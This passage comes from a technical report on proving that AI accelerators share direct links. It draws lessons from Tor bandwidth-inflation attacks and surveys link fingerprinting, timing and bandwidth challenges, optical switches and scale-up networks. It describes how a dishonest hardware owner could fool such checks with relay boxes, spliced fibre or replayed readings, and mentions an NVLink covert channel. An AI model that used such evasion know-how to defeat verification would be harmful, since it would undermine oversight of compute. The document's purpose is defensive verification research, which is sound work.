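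The inflation figures aren't strictly comparable. Those for TorFlow and EigenSpeed come from particular attacks, and a better attack might exceed them. The other two are theoretical limits. FlashFlow's limit also assumes that each relay has a machine to itself.

### One machine with many relays

In TorMult, an attack by Sendner and colleagues, an operator runs several relays on one machine. When a test of one relay begins, the machine drops all user traffic and gives that relay its entire capacity. Ten relays on a 100 MB/s machine can therefore each measure at 100 MB/s, and Tor credits the operator with 1,000 MB/s.

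In a private test network, the inflation was close to the number of relays on the machine. The attack weakens if Tor tests two of the relays at once, which rarely happens because six authorities each run only four or five tests at a time across some 7,000 relays. Sendner and colleagues calculate that inflation grows almost in proportion to the number of relays up to about 15, and stays at or above 76 per cent of that rate for larger groups. They estimate that ten servers running groups of 109 relays could attract half of Tor's traffic.

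FlashFlow can also credit two relays on one machine with the machine's full capacity each if it measures them at different times. Traudt and colleagues suggest measuring suspected pairs simultaneously, so that the relays have to divide the capacity between them and each gets credit only for its share. Limiting the number of relays per IP address is less effective because one machine can have many addresses.

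That limit has also loosened. It used to be two relays per address, but a June 2026 copy of the Tor Project's *Consensus Health* page shows one of the network's authorities voting for eight. The page also lists several settings named after sbws, which suggests that Tor still uses it. FlashFlow doesn't appear to have replaced sbws.

Tor's independent measurements of the same relay can differ considerably. Nothing to Hide's *View Relay "bauruine"* page for August 2026 shows a relay that four of the six authorities had measured, and the highest result was 3.3 times the lowest. A single example doesn't establish how common such differences are, but it illustrates why Tor combines several measurers' results.

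### Applying the lessons to accelerator links

In an adjacency proof, the link speed that the owner's software displays is equivalent to a Tor relay's self-report, and the verifier should ignore it. A signed counter reading from an honest chip is better evidence, but if both chips are compromised, their matching readings are no better than the speeds that attackers reported for each other in EigenSpeed. PeerFlow's method of discarding extreme reports could help if an owner had extracted keys from a few chips out of thousands, but not if the owner controlled the firmware of the whole pod.

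Tor's experience with TorFlow and sbws suggests that a test should either look exactly like normal traffic or use the link's full capacity. Hiding a test is difficult in a data centre, because the owner schedules the normal traffic and would notice any that its own jobs didn't produce. Saturating the link is more practical, and a timed bandwidth challenge already does this. Even if the owner recognises the challenge and pauses all other traffic, the link can't carry more than its true capacity.

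An owner who favours the test usually doesn't undermine a minimum-bandwidth claim, because the claim is about what the path can carry. Favouring the test does matter to a cloud customer, because the provider could throttle the link again afterwards. Saturation doesn't help find a hidden link, because an owner who recognises the test can slow the link down.

Checking the content of the data is as important on a chip link as it is in Tor. The keyed digest in a timed bandwidth challenge covers all the data, but computing it at full speed would probably require new circuitry. FlashFlow's spot checks suggest a less demanding version, in which B returns the packets and A compares a secret random sample with stored copies. For 90 GB in 256-byte packets, checking one in 100,000 means storing about 3,500 packets, less than 1 MB. If B forged even 1 per cent of its replies, its chance of escaping detection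 would be less than one in a quadrillion. However, the return path would also have to carry 90 GB, and B would have to encrypt the replies with a key locked in its port, so that a box beside A couldn't produce them. This design is extrapolated from Tor and has not been tested.

Simultaneous testing may be the most useful idea to borrow. Suppose an owner has moved 36 of a rack's 72 GPUs into the next room, close enough for software timing to miss the change. One bundle of fibre joins the two halves and carries 1,500 GB/s each way, as much as a single GPU's NVLink. If the verifier tests one pair at a time, the owner can give each pair the whole bundle in turn, and all 1,296 pairs between the rooms can pass a 90 GB challenge. If the verifier tests 36 of these pairs at once, 3.24 TB has to cross the bundle, which takes 2.16 seconds, far longer than a 100 ms deadline allows.

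The verifier doesn't need to know which GPUs the owner has moved. If it divides all 72 into random pairs, about 18 of the 36 pairs will span the two rooms, which is still far more than the bundle can carry. But each GPU should be in only one pair at a time. If a GPU exchanged data with all 71 others at once, it would have only about 21 GB/s for each, and even genuine links would fail the test.

Testing several accelerators simultaneously also makes it harder for one box with copies of their keys to impersonate them. The box can impersonate them one after another through a single fast port, but to impersonate them all at once it needs enough bandwidth for all of them.

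Tor relays have no attested hardware, and anyone can create a new relay identity at almost no cost, so Tor has to work out which relays share a machine. Accelerator manufacturers can certify each chip, so an owner can't add identities without stealing keys. But FlashFlow relies on trusted outsiders to measure bandwidth, while a test between two accelerators relies on chips in the owner's possession. FlashFlow's inflation limit wouldn't apply if those chips were compromised. Its accuracy figures don't carry over either, because a Rubin GPU's NVLink is more than 13,000 times as fast as the fastest relay in Traudt and colleagues' internet tests.

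FlashFlow measures the total traffic a Tor relay can forward, regardless of where the traffic comes from, so it can add up the results from all its measurers. But an adjacency claim is about one pair of chips, so the verifier would need a separate result for each link. If all seven neighbours in an eight-chip mesh loaded chip B at once, a slow link from A might lower the total only slightly and go unnoticed.

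## Recognising a link by its physical characteristics

A relay box on a cable of the original length may add too little delay for a timing test to detect, and it also passes a bandwidth challenge if it carries the full data rate. But connecting different hardware to the end of the wire changes the wire's electrical behaviour. A verifier can therefore measure the connection's properties when it is known to be genuine, a step called enrolment, and use these properties as a link fingerprint to check later that the same connection is still there.

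Link fingerprints depend on small manufacturing differences. Two cables from one production line differ slightly in the width and spacing of their conductors, and no factory can control those differences well enough to make an exact copy. A circuit that turns such differences into an identifying number is called a physically unclonable function (PUF). Most PUFs identify one chip, but some researchers have applied the idea to the wires between chips. Their experiments used test boards, memory buses and reconfigurable chips, not NVLink or other links between accelerators.

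### What a verifier can measure

At a signal speed of 0.2 m/ns, each extra millimetre of copper adds 5 picoseconds of delay. A link has many parallel wires, and the small differences in their delays form a pattern.

A second property is impedance, the ratio of voltage to current in a travelling signal, which varies slightly along any wire. Time-domain reflectometry sends a sharp voltage step down the wire and records the reflections. Where the impedance changes from *Z*_0 to *Z*, the wire reflects a fraction

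(*Z* − *Z*_0)/(*Z* + *Z*_0)

of the signal's voltage. A change from 50 to 52 ohms therefore reflects about 2 per cent. A reflection that returns after time *t* comes from a distance of *vt*/2, so the recording shows the impedance at each point along the wire.

Ports also collect some of this information during link training, when each receiver chooses filter values, called equalisation settings, to undo the cable's distortion. Reading these settings would need no new measuring circuit, but they are coarse, so two cables of the same type and length may well produce the same ones. They can also change whenever the link retrains.

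Reflectometry also works on optical fibre. Tiny irregularities in the glass scatter a little light back towards the source, in a pattern particular to each fibre. An optical switch that moved the light to another fibre would change the pattern.

None of these measurements reaches past a retimer or switch, so the verifier needs a separate fingerprint for each stretch of wire.

### Delay fingerprints between dies

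Deric and Holcomb (2022), in *Know Time to Die*, tested delay fingerprints on the wires between chiplets. They wanted a trusted chiplet to be able to check whether someone had replaced its neighbour or tapped the wires. Their prototype ran on a Xilinx FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange. This model consists of three dies on a silicon interposer, a base layer that contains the wires between them. The measurement works as follows:

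1. The trusted die asks its neighbour to send a known, non-secret pattern of bits.
2. The trusted die samples each wire at a moment set by its own clock, and shifts that clock in steps of about 14 ps. If it samples too early, it records a 0 where the signal is changing to a 1.
3. It estimates the clock setting at which it would misread exactly half of these changes, which gives the wire's delay.
4. It does this for 288 wires, groups them into 144 pairs, and subtracts one delay in each pair from the other.

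The subtraction removes most of the effects that both wires share, such as clock noise. Deric and Holcomb compared two fingerprints by adding up how much the 144 results differed.

They repeated the measurement 100 times on each of 20 FPGAs rented from Amazon, then made 10,000 random comparisons between fingerprints from the same FPGA and 10,000 between fingerprints from different FPGAs. Fingerprints from the same FPGA differed by 68.3 ps on average and by at most 124.0 ps. Those from different FPGAs differed by 847.7 ps on average and by at least 686.1 ps, so any threshold between 124 and 686 ps would have sorted every comparison correctly.

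Deric and Holcomb also fitted normal curves to the results and calculated an error rate of about 2 in 10^24 at a threshold of 150 ps. The wide gap between the two groups is good evidence that the method works, but the calculated rate deserves little weight because it depends on how often extreme readings occur, and 20 chips are too few to measure that.

The experiment showed that the method can tell one FPGA from another, but it didn't include physical tampering, a gap that *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023) also points out. Deric and Holcomb only estimated the effect of a probe, based on the electrical load it would add. They expect a fine probe to slow a wire by about 4 per cent, or 27 ps for a typical wire, which is several times the 5.9 ps by which a single pair usually differs between two FPGAs.

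Tapping one wire with a probe would raise the total difference by at most 27 ps, from 68 to about 95 ps on average. Untouched chips sometimes differed by more than 95 ps, so a test based on the total would miss the probe. Deric and Holcomb acknowledge that detecting probes may require a test sensitive to changes in a few wires.

Heat caused more trouble. When they warmed an FPGA by about 25°C, the average delay rose by 3.7 per cent, and some wires slowed twice as much as others. Without a correction, a chip's delays when hot differed from its delays when cool almost as much as from another chip's. The drift was close to linear, so they measured how strongly each wire responded and used the average change across all wires to correct each wire's delay. This removed most of the error without a thermometer.

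The test showed no sign of ageing, but it lasted only about three hours, and a data centre may run its accelerators for years. The temperature was 25°C for the first half of the test and 50°C for the second.

The method also relies on the sender transmitting its clock along with the data, as chiplet links do. Deric and Holcomb expect they can adapt it to other chiplet interfaces, such as Intel's. A port that recovers its clock from the data can't measure delay this way, because a delay in the data also delays the recovered clock. It would have to compare the wires with one another instead.

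MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that helped fund this work, now has a US patent on the approach, dated 23 June 2026 in MITRE's *Delay-based Physical Unclonable Functions for Chiplet Interconnects* (2026). The patent covers a chiplet that requests a signal from its neighbour, measures a first signature, and uses it as the baseline for later ones. The patent shows that MITRE thinks the method is worth protecting, but adds no evidence about how well it works.

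Other chiplet research depends even more on a shared package. *ChipletQuake* (2025) looks for tampering by measuring changes in the impedance of the power wiring that serves neighbouring chiplets. Accelerators in separate packages don't share an interposer, and the power wiring between them is much longer and less direct.

### Detecting an inserted device

Circuit boards are a closer comparison because their wires are longer and connect separate packages. Reflectometers, the usual instruments for measuring reflections, are unsuitable for permanent installation. According to *A High-Performance, Reconfigurable, Fully Integrated Time-Domain Reflectometry Architecture Using Digital I/Os* (2021), those with enough resolution for fast links are large and often too expensive.

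In *A Bus Authentication and Anti-Probing Architecture Extending Hardware Trusted Computing Base* (2020), Xu, Mauldin and colleagues built a small device that measures reflections on a wire while the wire carries ordinary data. It uses the data's own voltage changes as the test signal. A comparator, a circuit that only reports which of two voltages is higher, compares the reflection with a varying reference voltage. Random noise makes the result vary, so the proportion of "higher" results over many repetitions gives the reflected voltage. By shifting the sampling time in steps of 11 ps, the device can distinguish points on the wire less than a millimetre apart.

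The team measured six 25 cm wires on a circuit board 8,192 times. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the test rejects genuine wires as often as it accepts wrong ones. It was below 0.06 per cent at room temperature, 0.14 per cent when the temperature varied between 23 and 75°C, and up to 0.27 per cent when the team shook the board.

They then tampered with the connection in three ways:

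- They replaced the chip at the far end with another of the same model, which produced a large reflection from that end.
- They soldered a tapping wire to the connection, which caused a change that remained after they removed the wire.
- They held a magnetic probe near the wire without touching it. This had the smallest effect, but the circuit still detected the probe and showed where it was.

The chip-replacement result is the most useful one for an adjacency proof. An owner who disconnects accelerator B and attaches a relay box can keep A's cable, so most of the fingerprint stays the same. But the relay's input circuit differs from B's, so the end of the profile should reveal the swap however quickly the relay forwards data.

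Applying this to accelerators would still take considerable engineering. The prototype ran at 156.25 Mb/s, and a 200 Gb/s wire is 1,280 times faster. The prototype also needed a comparator and a signal coupler on the board, which could disturb such a fast signal.

False alarms are also a problem. Each check takes up to 50 microseconds, so a continuous monitor could make 20,000 checks a second. At an error rate of 0.06 per cent, it would reject a genuine wire about 12 times a second. Combining readings from many wires should help. Xu and colleagues expect accuracy to improve exponentially with the number of wires, but they did not test this.

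Much of the same team tried a simpler method on a working memory bus in *Runtime Detection of Probing/Tampering on Interconnecting Buses* (2021). A device attached to a wire slightly shifts the timing of the signal where it leaves the sending chip. The team set a circuit to sample the outgoing signal just as it changed from 0 to 1, so the circuit recorded a 1 about half the time. A shift of a few picoseconds changes that proportion noticeably.

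The bus ran at 2,400 million transfers a second and kept working normally during the test. The circuit detected two different adapter boards inserted between the processor board and the memory module, and an electrical probe at either of two points. An earlier method by Oksman could also detect an inserted board, by causing memory errors and studying their pattern, but it had to stop the whole system.

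Chilling the memory module with freezing spray also changed the reading. Xu and colleagues treat this as a success because thieves cool memory chips to preserve the data in them. With a link fingerprint, however, an abrupt change in cooling could look like tampering. Measuring only the timing shift also gives much less information than a full impedance profile, and an owner might be able to cancel the shift by adding one component.

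### Latency maps of rented GPUs

Alpay and Alpay, who found a 15.5 ns delay inside NVIDIA's B200, also tested whether timing can identify an individual GPU. They rented five NVIDIA GPUs: a V100, an H200, an RTX 5090, an RTX PRO 6000 and a B200. A GPU contains many processing blocks, called streaming multiprocessors, which take slightly different times to reach the same memory depending on where they are on the chip. A table of these times is called a latency map.

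The map was very stable, typically varying by 0.09 clock cycles during six hours at full load on the RTX 5090. Alpay and Alpay then compared this GPU with the RTX PRO 6000. After removing differences in overall speed, they assigned all 358 multiprocessors to the correct GPU from the pattern of each one's delays.

These two GPUs are different products, though, with 170 and 188 multiprocessors. The result doesn't show that the method can distinguish two GPUs of the same model, and Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier studies for that. A verifier with a rack of 72 identical GPUs would need this ability.

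On the B200, reads took about 278 cycles within one die and 308 cycles between the two dies, a difference of 30. The H200 produced nearly the same result, with two groups of 66 multiprocessors and a penalty of 31 cycles, although its processor is a single die with a cache split in two. A verifier therefore can't conclude from a jump of this size that a signal has crossed from one die to another without also knowing how the chip is designed.

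The study measures timing only within one GPU package, so it can't prove that two accelerators share a link. At most it could help confirm that the accelerator at one end is the one the verifier enrolled. Even that requires an honest host, because the certificate contains hashes of the readings but no signature from the GPU. The hashes show that nobody has altered the readings since they were recorded, but not which GPU produced them.

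A similar program could include the link in the map by timing reads from another GPU's memory over NVLink. These timings would probably also include delays from switches and other traffic. Alpay and Alpay did not try this approach.

### Contention on a shared link

When two programs send data over the same link, each can slow the other down. Security researchers study this effect because it leaks information between users who share a machine. Without special permissions, Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (*Beyond the Bridge*, 2024) sent hidden messages between two GPUs by creating and measuring congestion on NVLink. They reached 45.5 kilobits per second with few errors, and could also use traffic on the link to identify which application someone else was running.

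A verifier could use contention to test whether two transfers share a path. The verifier would run one transfer from A to B continuously while switching another, known to use the declared link, on and off in a random pattern. If the first transfer slowed down in the same pattern, the two probably shared part of their path. At the rate Zhang and colleagues achieved, a 64-bit pattern would take about 1.4 milliseconds.

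Programs might be competing for the receiving GPU's cache or memory rather than for the link, so the verifier would need control tests that load the cache and memory without using the link.

Switches also make contention harder to interpret. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's NVSwitch chips let every GPU in an eight-GPU H100 server communicate at full speed simultaneously. Traffic from A to B should therefore have almost no effect on traffic from C to D, even though both pass through the switches. Two transfers to B would still compete for B's ports, so contention mainly shows which transfers share an endpoint. If separate pairs slow each other down, the owner may have replaced part of the switched network with something with less bandwidth.

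Contention between transfers is weak evidence of a direct link if a capable owner is trying to fake one. The transfers would still contend if a relay carried all the traffic, and software that detects the pattern could slow the first transfer on purpose.

### Enrolment, repairs and dishonest chips

The verifier has to make sure that no relay is present when it records the fingerprint. A manufacturer can enrol wires inside a package at the factory, but not cables connected later in a data centre. An inspector would have to examine those links after installation. If each GPU in a Vera Rubin NVL72 has one link to each switch, there are 2,592 links to enrol. The measurements could be automatic and take a few seconds, but checking that every path is free of extra equipment would take much longer.

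*InterPUF* (2026) proposes a self-check that doesn't need a previously enrolled fingerprint. Switches in the interposer can send a signal along a straight or a crossed route. The crossed route should always take longer, so the check would detect tampering that disturbs this relationship. The results come from simulation, and the method needs switches built into the wiring, which an ordinary cable doesn't have.

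Repairs create an opportunity to cheat. Replacing a cable changes the link's fingerprint completely, and replacing the chip at either end changes part of it. Because hardware does fail, a verifier can't treat every mismatch as fraud. An owner could therefore report a broken cable, install a relay along with the replacement, and ask for the link to be enrolled again. To prevent this, the inspector would have to return for each repair, or the owner would have to leave the link out of the claim until the next visit.

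Ageing changes a link gradually, so it needs a different rule. The verifier could update the stored fingerprint after each successful check and reject only sudden changes. Inserting a relay should cause a sudden change, but so might moving a rack or restarting it after a long shutdown. An owner could also try to hide a modification by making it in many small steps.

Researchers disagree about whether the fingerprint has to be secret. Xu and colleagues argue that an attacker can't use a stolen impedance profile without the original wire. Deric and Holcomb's defence partly depends on secrecy, because someone who swaps a chiplet has to match its delays without access to the trusted die's measurements. An accelerator's owner has the original cable, good instruments and plenty of time. An owner who knew the delay pattern might imitate it using a relay box with an adjustable delay on each wire.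 Imitating reflections to within a millimetre would be harder, but encrypting the readings for the verifier would be safer in either case.

Finally, the chip that measures the fingerprint must not be compromised. The reading is nearly the same every time, so a compromised chip could save one and return it indefinitely. A new nonce doesn't prevent this, because the chip can sign it together with the old reading. Measuring from both ends helps if at least one chip has not been compromised. If both have, an inspector could connect a separate reflectometer to the cable, but would have to unplug the cable first, and plugging it back in could slightly change the fingerprint at the connector.

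## Optical links, switches and long-reach scale-up networks

Timing tests and link fingerprints work best on a short copper cable that stays where the inspector saw it. Most scale-up links inside a rack are still cables of this kind. But manufacturers want to join more accelerators than one rack can hold, which requires longer links, more layers of switches and, in some systems, mirrors that rewire the network between jobs.

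### Why copper stops at a few metres

Copper weakens a fast signal more than a slow one, and the loss compounds with distance. If one metre of cable leaves a tenth of the signal's voltage, two metres leave a hundredth. At 200 Gb/s per lane (one of the parallel channels in a link), a symbol lasts 10 picoseconds and can have any of four voltage levels, so the receiver can't tolerate much loss. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026) puts copper's limit at this speed at two metres. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, 2026) gives about one metre for copper and one kilometre for optics. Madhavan's figures come from a talk for Lightmatter, which sells optical interconnects and so has an interest in a low figure for copper.

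Neither limit is a problem for the Vera Rubin NVL72. According to NVIDIA, the rack's spine holds 5,000 copper cables totaling just over two miles, or an average of about 65 cm each. Rubin's ports also send and receive on the same wires at the same time, which doubles the bandwidth without adding wires.

### Ways to reach further

A retimer recovers the bits and the clock from a weakened signal, then sends out a fresh copy. An active electrical cable is a copper cable with retimers built into its ends. NAND Research's *NVIDIA Optics Supply Chain* gives these cables a reach of roughly three metres at 200 Gb/s per lane. The reach is longer at lower lane speeds, so active cables can connect NVIDIA's LPX racks, which hold inference accelerators designed by Groq and use 100 Gb/s lanes between racks.

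In an optical link, a pluggable module at the edge of the tray usually converts the electrical signal to light. The signal first has to cross 15 to 30 cm of copper to reach the module, so the module contains a digital signal processor (DSP) that repairs it, much as a retimer would. Linear pluggable modules omit the DSP and rely on the chip's own port to drive the optics. Co-packaged optics move the conversion into the same package as the chip or switch, which shortens the copper to tens of millimetres and makes the DSP unnecessary.

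Power is a major reason NVIDIA still prefers copper. A 1.6 Tb/s pluggable module draws about 30 W, so carrying one Rubin GPU's 12 Tb/s of outgoing NVLink traffic would take about 225 W at the GPU's end and as much again at the switch. Patel and colleagues estimate that co-packaged optics in one of NVIDIA's network switches draw 4 to 5 W per 800 Gb/s. At that rate, the GPU's end would draw about 70 W instead of 225 W.

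| Type of link | Reach | Delay at each end, each way | Bandwidth | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive copper | 1–2 m at 200 Gb/s per lane | none | 1,500 GB/s each way per GPU | Vera Rubin NVL72, in production |
| Active electrical cable | about 3 m at 200 Gb/s per lane | 20 ns, assumed | 100 Gb/s per lane | links between LPX racks, announced 2026 |
| Pluggable optics | up to about 1 km | under 100 ns, design target | 1.6 Tb/s per module | NVIDIA's Polyphe prototype |
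| Co-packaged optics | up to about 1 km | 5 ns, assumed | 1.6 Tb/s per optical engine | NVIDIA's network switches; planned for NVLink |

The two assumed delays are round numbers for illustration. *Mission Apollo* (Urata, Liu and colleagues, 2022), an account of Google's optical switches, gives the 100 ns target for transceivers that serve machine learning.

### Scale-up networks beyond one rack

NVIDIA plans to join eight racks of its next GPU, Rubin Ultra, into a system called NVL576, in which 576 GPUs share one NVLink network. Copper will carry traffic within each rack, and optics will carry it between racks. Polyphe, a working prototype made with older GPUs, already uses this arrangement, with pluggable optical modules. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, expect the finished system to use co-packaged optics but note that NVIDIA hasn't confirmed this. They think NVIDIA will build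 only a few NVL576 systems, for testing.

Larger volumes should come with the following generation, Feynman, which Wccftech's *NVIDIA Fast-Forwarded Co-Packaged Optics Five Years Ahead of Schedule* dates to 2028. Its largest system will connect 1,152 GPUs. Accounts differ on whether that system will still use copper. NVIDIA's chief executive told analysts it would be "all CPO" (co-packaged optics), but the company's technical description mentions optics only between racks. Patel and colleagues expect copper inside the racks.

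Other companies have used long scale-up links for years. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, connects 384 accelerators across 16 racks with optical links. Google's design, described in *TPU v4* (2023), uses electrical cables to wire 64 chips into a 4 × 4 × 4 cube that fits in one rack, and optical fibre to join the cubes. Each of a cube's six faces has 16 chips, so 96 connections leave the cube. In a full system of 4,096 chips, a quarter of all links are therefore optical.

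### Timing a long link

Light takes about 5 ns to cross a metre of fibre, so a genuine 100 m link has a round trip of 1,000 ns plus the 154 ns of electronics from the earlier latency budget. If a verifier sets one limit for the whole system, it has to be at least 1,154 ns, which is too loose to detect relays on much shorter links. Two chips joined by 40 m of fibre would have 600 ns to spare. That is enough time for the relay boxes in the earlier examples, which add only 20 ns, or for an ordinary packet switch, which adds 200 ns if it takes 100 ns each way.

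A separate limit for each link is better. An inspector would measure every fibre, and a 2 m copper cable would keep its 3 m bound while a 100 m fibre would get a bound of about 150 m. Even knowing a fibre's exact length doesn't rule out a relay, because two relay boxes add only as much delay as 2 m of fibre. An owner could cut 2 m from a coil of slack fibre and insert the boxes without changing the round-trip time, which isn't possible with a 2 m copper cable because it has no slack.

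Pluggable modules cause a further problem because the owner can replace them with another manufacturer's modules that fit the same sockets. A round trip passes through a module four times, so if the verifier allows 100 ns for each pass, an owner who fitted much faster modules could gain nearly 400 ns, enough for a round trip over about 40 m of extra fibre. Co-packaged optics are better for a verifier because the manufacturer fixes their delay and the owner can't replace them without opening the package.

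Timing can still show whether the chips are in the same building. A bound of 150 m would reveal that an owner had moved half a pod to another site, and over such distances the uncertainty in the electronics hardly matters.

### Bandwidth and fingerprints over fibre

As the earlier relay example showed, a few hundred metres of fibre barely affect a 90 GB bandwidth challenge. The added delay matters only in the very short version of the test. With a 1.5 MB burst and a deadline of 1.67 microseconds, a genuine 100 m link would take 2.17 microseconds and fail, so the verifier would have to extend the deadline by the fibre's delay.

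Electrical fingerprints lose most of their value on optical links because a reflection measurement stops at the optical module, so it covers the last few centimetres of copper and none of the fibre. The verifier would need optical reflectometry instead, which is difficult to use when the network contains an optical circuit switch.

An optical circuit switch steers light from one fibre to another, usually with tiny movable mirrors. It doesn't read the data, so it works with any protocol or speed and adds no delay except the travel time of the light. Google's switch, Palomar, can connect any of 136 fibres on one side to any of 136 on the other. Each new setting creates a link with a different length and fingerprint.

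Enrolling every possible link through one Palomar switch would take 18,496 measurements. Enrolling only the 272 fibres should be enough, because a link's delay is the sum of its two fibres' delays and a nearly constant delay inside the switch. The same may hold for optical fingerprints, since scattered light can pass back through the mirrors, but nobody appears to have tested this on an accelerator network.

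An undeclared optical switch would be hard to find by timing because it adds only about as much delay as a little extra fibre. It also weakens the light passing through it. Urata and colleagues give a worst-case loss of 2 dB for the Palomar switch, which is 37 per cent of the power, and some other types lose up to 6 dB, or 75 per cent. Optical ports commonly measure the power they receive, so a sudden drop would be worth investigating. However, a dirty connector can also cause a drop, and an owner could use a stronger laser to compensate for the switch's loss.

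### Pairs, ports and domains

When accelerators connect through switches, an adjacency claim could be about a pair of chips, a chip and a switch port, or a chip's membership of a domain, which is the set of chips that can all reach one another through the same switches. The NVL72 needs 2,556 pair claims, 2,592 switch-port claims (one for each link between a GPU and a switch), or 72 membership claims. Replacing one GPU invalidates 71 pair claims but only one membership claim.

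For a switched network, it is better to prove that both accelerators are members of the network than that they share a direct link. In an NVL72, every GPU reaches every other through the same 36 switches, so no pair has a distinct connection to prove. The verifier still has to measure the path one link at a time, because the cable between a chip and a switch is the longest stretch that a timing test or fingerprint can examine without a switch in the way. The verifier then infers membership from the results for each port.

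The claim should allow for failures. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) describes Helios, a rack in which each of 72 GPUs has 18 scale-up connections to separate switch trays. If one path fails, the GPU stays in the domain, presumably with 17/18 of its bandwidth. Defining membership by a minimum total bandwidth would still count that GPU as a member, while requiring every listed port to work would exclude it.

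Software can also divide a domain. Helios lets customers split the rack into isolated groups called vPods, so two GPUs may share every switch and still be unable to exchange data. A cloud customer who rents eight GPUs needs to know that they are in the same vPod, but a regulator limiting cluster size should count all 72 GPUs in the rack, because the operator can remove the division with a command.

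In a system with two layers of switches, the claim also has to specify which layer connects the two GPUs. NVL576 will have 165,600 pairs of GPUs, and in 88 per cent of them the two GPUs will be in different racks. Traffic between racks will cross more switches and longer fibre than traffic within a rack, and it may have less bandwidth if the racks share connections. The claim "member of the same NVLink domain" would be true of every pair, so a verifier couldn't use it to determine which of these paths a pair had.

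### Links that last for a limited time

Two chips connected through an optical circuit switch may stop being direct neighbours within a second, so how long a proof remains useful depends on the switch. *SHORTCUT* (Hammer, Juerss and Schmid, 2025) collects figures for several prototypes, and Urata and colleagues describe a robotic type that moves fibres.

| Switch type | Time to change a connection | Ports |
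|---|---|---|
| Robotic patch panel | minutes | 1,008 |
| Movable mirrors | 15 ms | 320 |
| Silicon photonics | 7 microseconds | 32 |
| Rotor switch | 7 microseconds | 128 |
| Wavelength-routed | 100 ns | 8 |

Existing systems rarely use this speed. According to Hammer and colleagues, operators usually rewire before a job begins or between phases of communication. It would therefore be natural for a claim to cover one job and for the proof to take place during rewiring. When Google expands a data-centre network, it already takes traffic off the affected links, changes the mirrors, sends test packets and measures the error rate before putting the links back into service. The same procedure could include authentication and a timing test.

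Hammer and colleagues propose faster rewiring, with links changing during a single all-reduce, the operation in which chips combine their gradients. Their method starts with the chips in a ring, and later steps pair chips that are far apart on it. The switch gives such a pair a direct link whenever the time saved exceeds the time spent rewiring. In simulations with 128 chips and a 10 microsecond switch, the method was up to seven times as fast as the standard ring method. The gains were for small and medium messages, and nobody has shown them on a real cluster. But if operators adopted the idea, a chip could have several different neighbours within a millisecond, which would change the problem of proving that two chips share a link.

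A latency test can show that an optical circuit was in place before the test began, but a bandwidth test may leave time to set one up. If A sends a challenge without warning and the answer arrives within 1.2 microseconds, the circuit must already have existed, because a mirror switch needs 15 ms to move. A 90 GB challenge with a 100 ms deadline leaves 40 ms to spare on a full-speed link, which is enough time for an owner to notice the test and move the mirrors. An owner with only a few fast fibres could therefore pass every bandwidth test by connecting them to each pair of accelerators in turn.

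A and B could repeat the timed exchange at short intervals to prove the link over a period instead of at one moment. Moving a link away and back takes two switch changes, or 30 ms in total with mirrors. If an exchange succeeds every 20 ms, the owner can't have used the circuit for anything else in between. With a 7 microsecond switch, the interval would have to be under 14 microseconds. That is too fast for software, but sending an 8-byte challenge that often would use almost no bandwidth (less than 1 MB/s). The signed report would then give a start and an end time, and the claim would lapse at the end unless the chips renewed it. This scheme is inferred from the switching times and has not been tried.

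To enforce a limit on cluster size, a verifier should count everything attached to an optical switch as potentially connected, not just each chip's current neighbours. A chip on a ring has two neighbours, but an operator could connect it to any chip on the other side of the switch within milliseconds. The verifier counts all 72 GPUs in a rack divided by software for the same reason.

### Scale-up traffic over Ethernet

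NVLink's proprietary protocol has given verifiers some protection, because a relay needs hardware that can communicate with an NVLink port. Ethernet removes most of that protection. AMD's Helios uses UALoE, which carries the UALink protocol over Ethernet, for the fast links among its GPUs. Ethernet switches, optical modules and test equipment are widely sold, so an owner would have far less to build to extend or relay such a link.

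Ethernet also makes it harder to tell whether a link belongs to a scale-up or a scale-out network. NVIDIA offers a rack that holds up to 256 Rubin GPUs in servers of eight. The GPUs use NVLink within a server and Ethernet between servers. The Ethernet links run over the rack's copper backplane, with a single layer of switches. This network uses a scale-out protocol but is laid out like a scale-up network. Its cable cartridges have the same shape as those in an NVLink rack, so an inspector couldn't tell the two apart by the form of the hardware alone.

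Counterpoint Research's *From Blackwell to Feynman* (2026) reports that NVIDIA is using the same optical hardware in its InfiniBand, Ethernet and NVLink switches to reduce costs. In March 2026, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made an agreement on optical connections for computing. If the agreement leads to interchangeable parts, those parts will work in relays as well as in genuine links.

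Bandwidth still distinguishes scale-up from scale-out networks. AMD's Helios has 260 TB/s of scale-up bandwidth for 72 GPUs. If that counts both directions, as NVIDIA's identical figure for its launch version of the NVL72 does, each GPU has about 1,800 GB/s each way. AMD's figure for scale-out bandwidth is up to 2.4 Tb/s (300 GB/s) per GPU, a sixth as much.

### Defining adjacency by performance or by wiring

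These changes strengthen the case for defining adjacency by performance. Two accelerators would count as adjacent if they could exchange at least a stated amount of data per second within a stated delay, regardless of what connected them. The definition wouldn't need rewriting when a manufacturer changed protocols or replaced copper with fibre.

Tests of long scale-up links have to rely mainly on bandwidth rather than delay. A round trip between two GPUs joined by 100 m of fibre and three switches, each adding 100 ns each way, takes about 1,754 ns, excluding any delay in the optics. On the earlier assumptions, a round trip between two GPUs in one rack that communicate through network cards takes 2,174 ns. Another 42 m of fibre would eliminate the difference, so no delay limit can reliably admit long scale-up links and exclude short network routes. A bandwidth threshold of 900 GB/s each way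 separates them easily.

That threshold would need regular revision. AMD states that network bandwidth has roughly doubled every two years, and at that rate a 300 GB/s network connection would reach 900 GB/s in a little over three years. If the regulator cares about capability, though, a network that fast should probably count as a high-bandwidth link.

The physical definition is still useful inside a sealed rack. Every cable is short, so a timing bound of a few metres is possible and leaves little room for a relay. NVIDIA's spine comes as up to four cartridges, assembled and tested before installation, and the manufacturer could record the cables' fingerprints at that stage. Rubin's two-way signalling may also help. A port that sends and receives on the same wires has to subtract its own echoes from the incoming signal, so its settings should contain information about the reflections on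 that cable. NVIDIA would have to provide those settings in a signed report, and someone would have to test whether they differ enough between cables.

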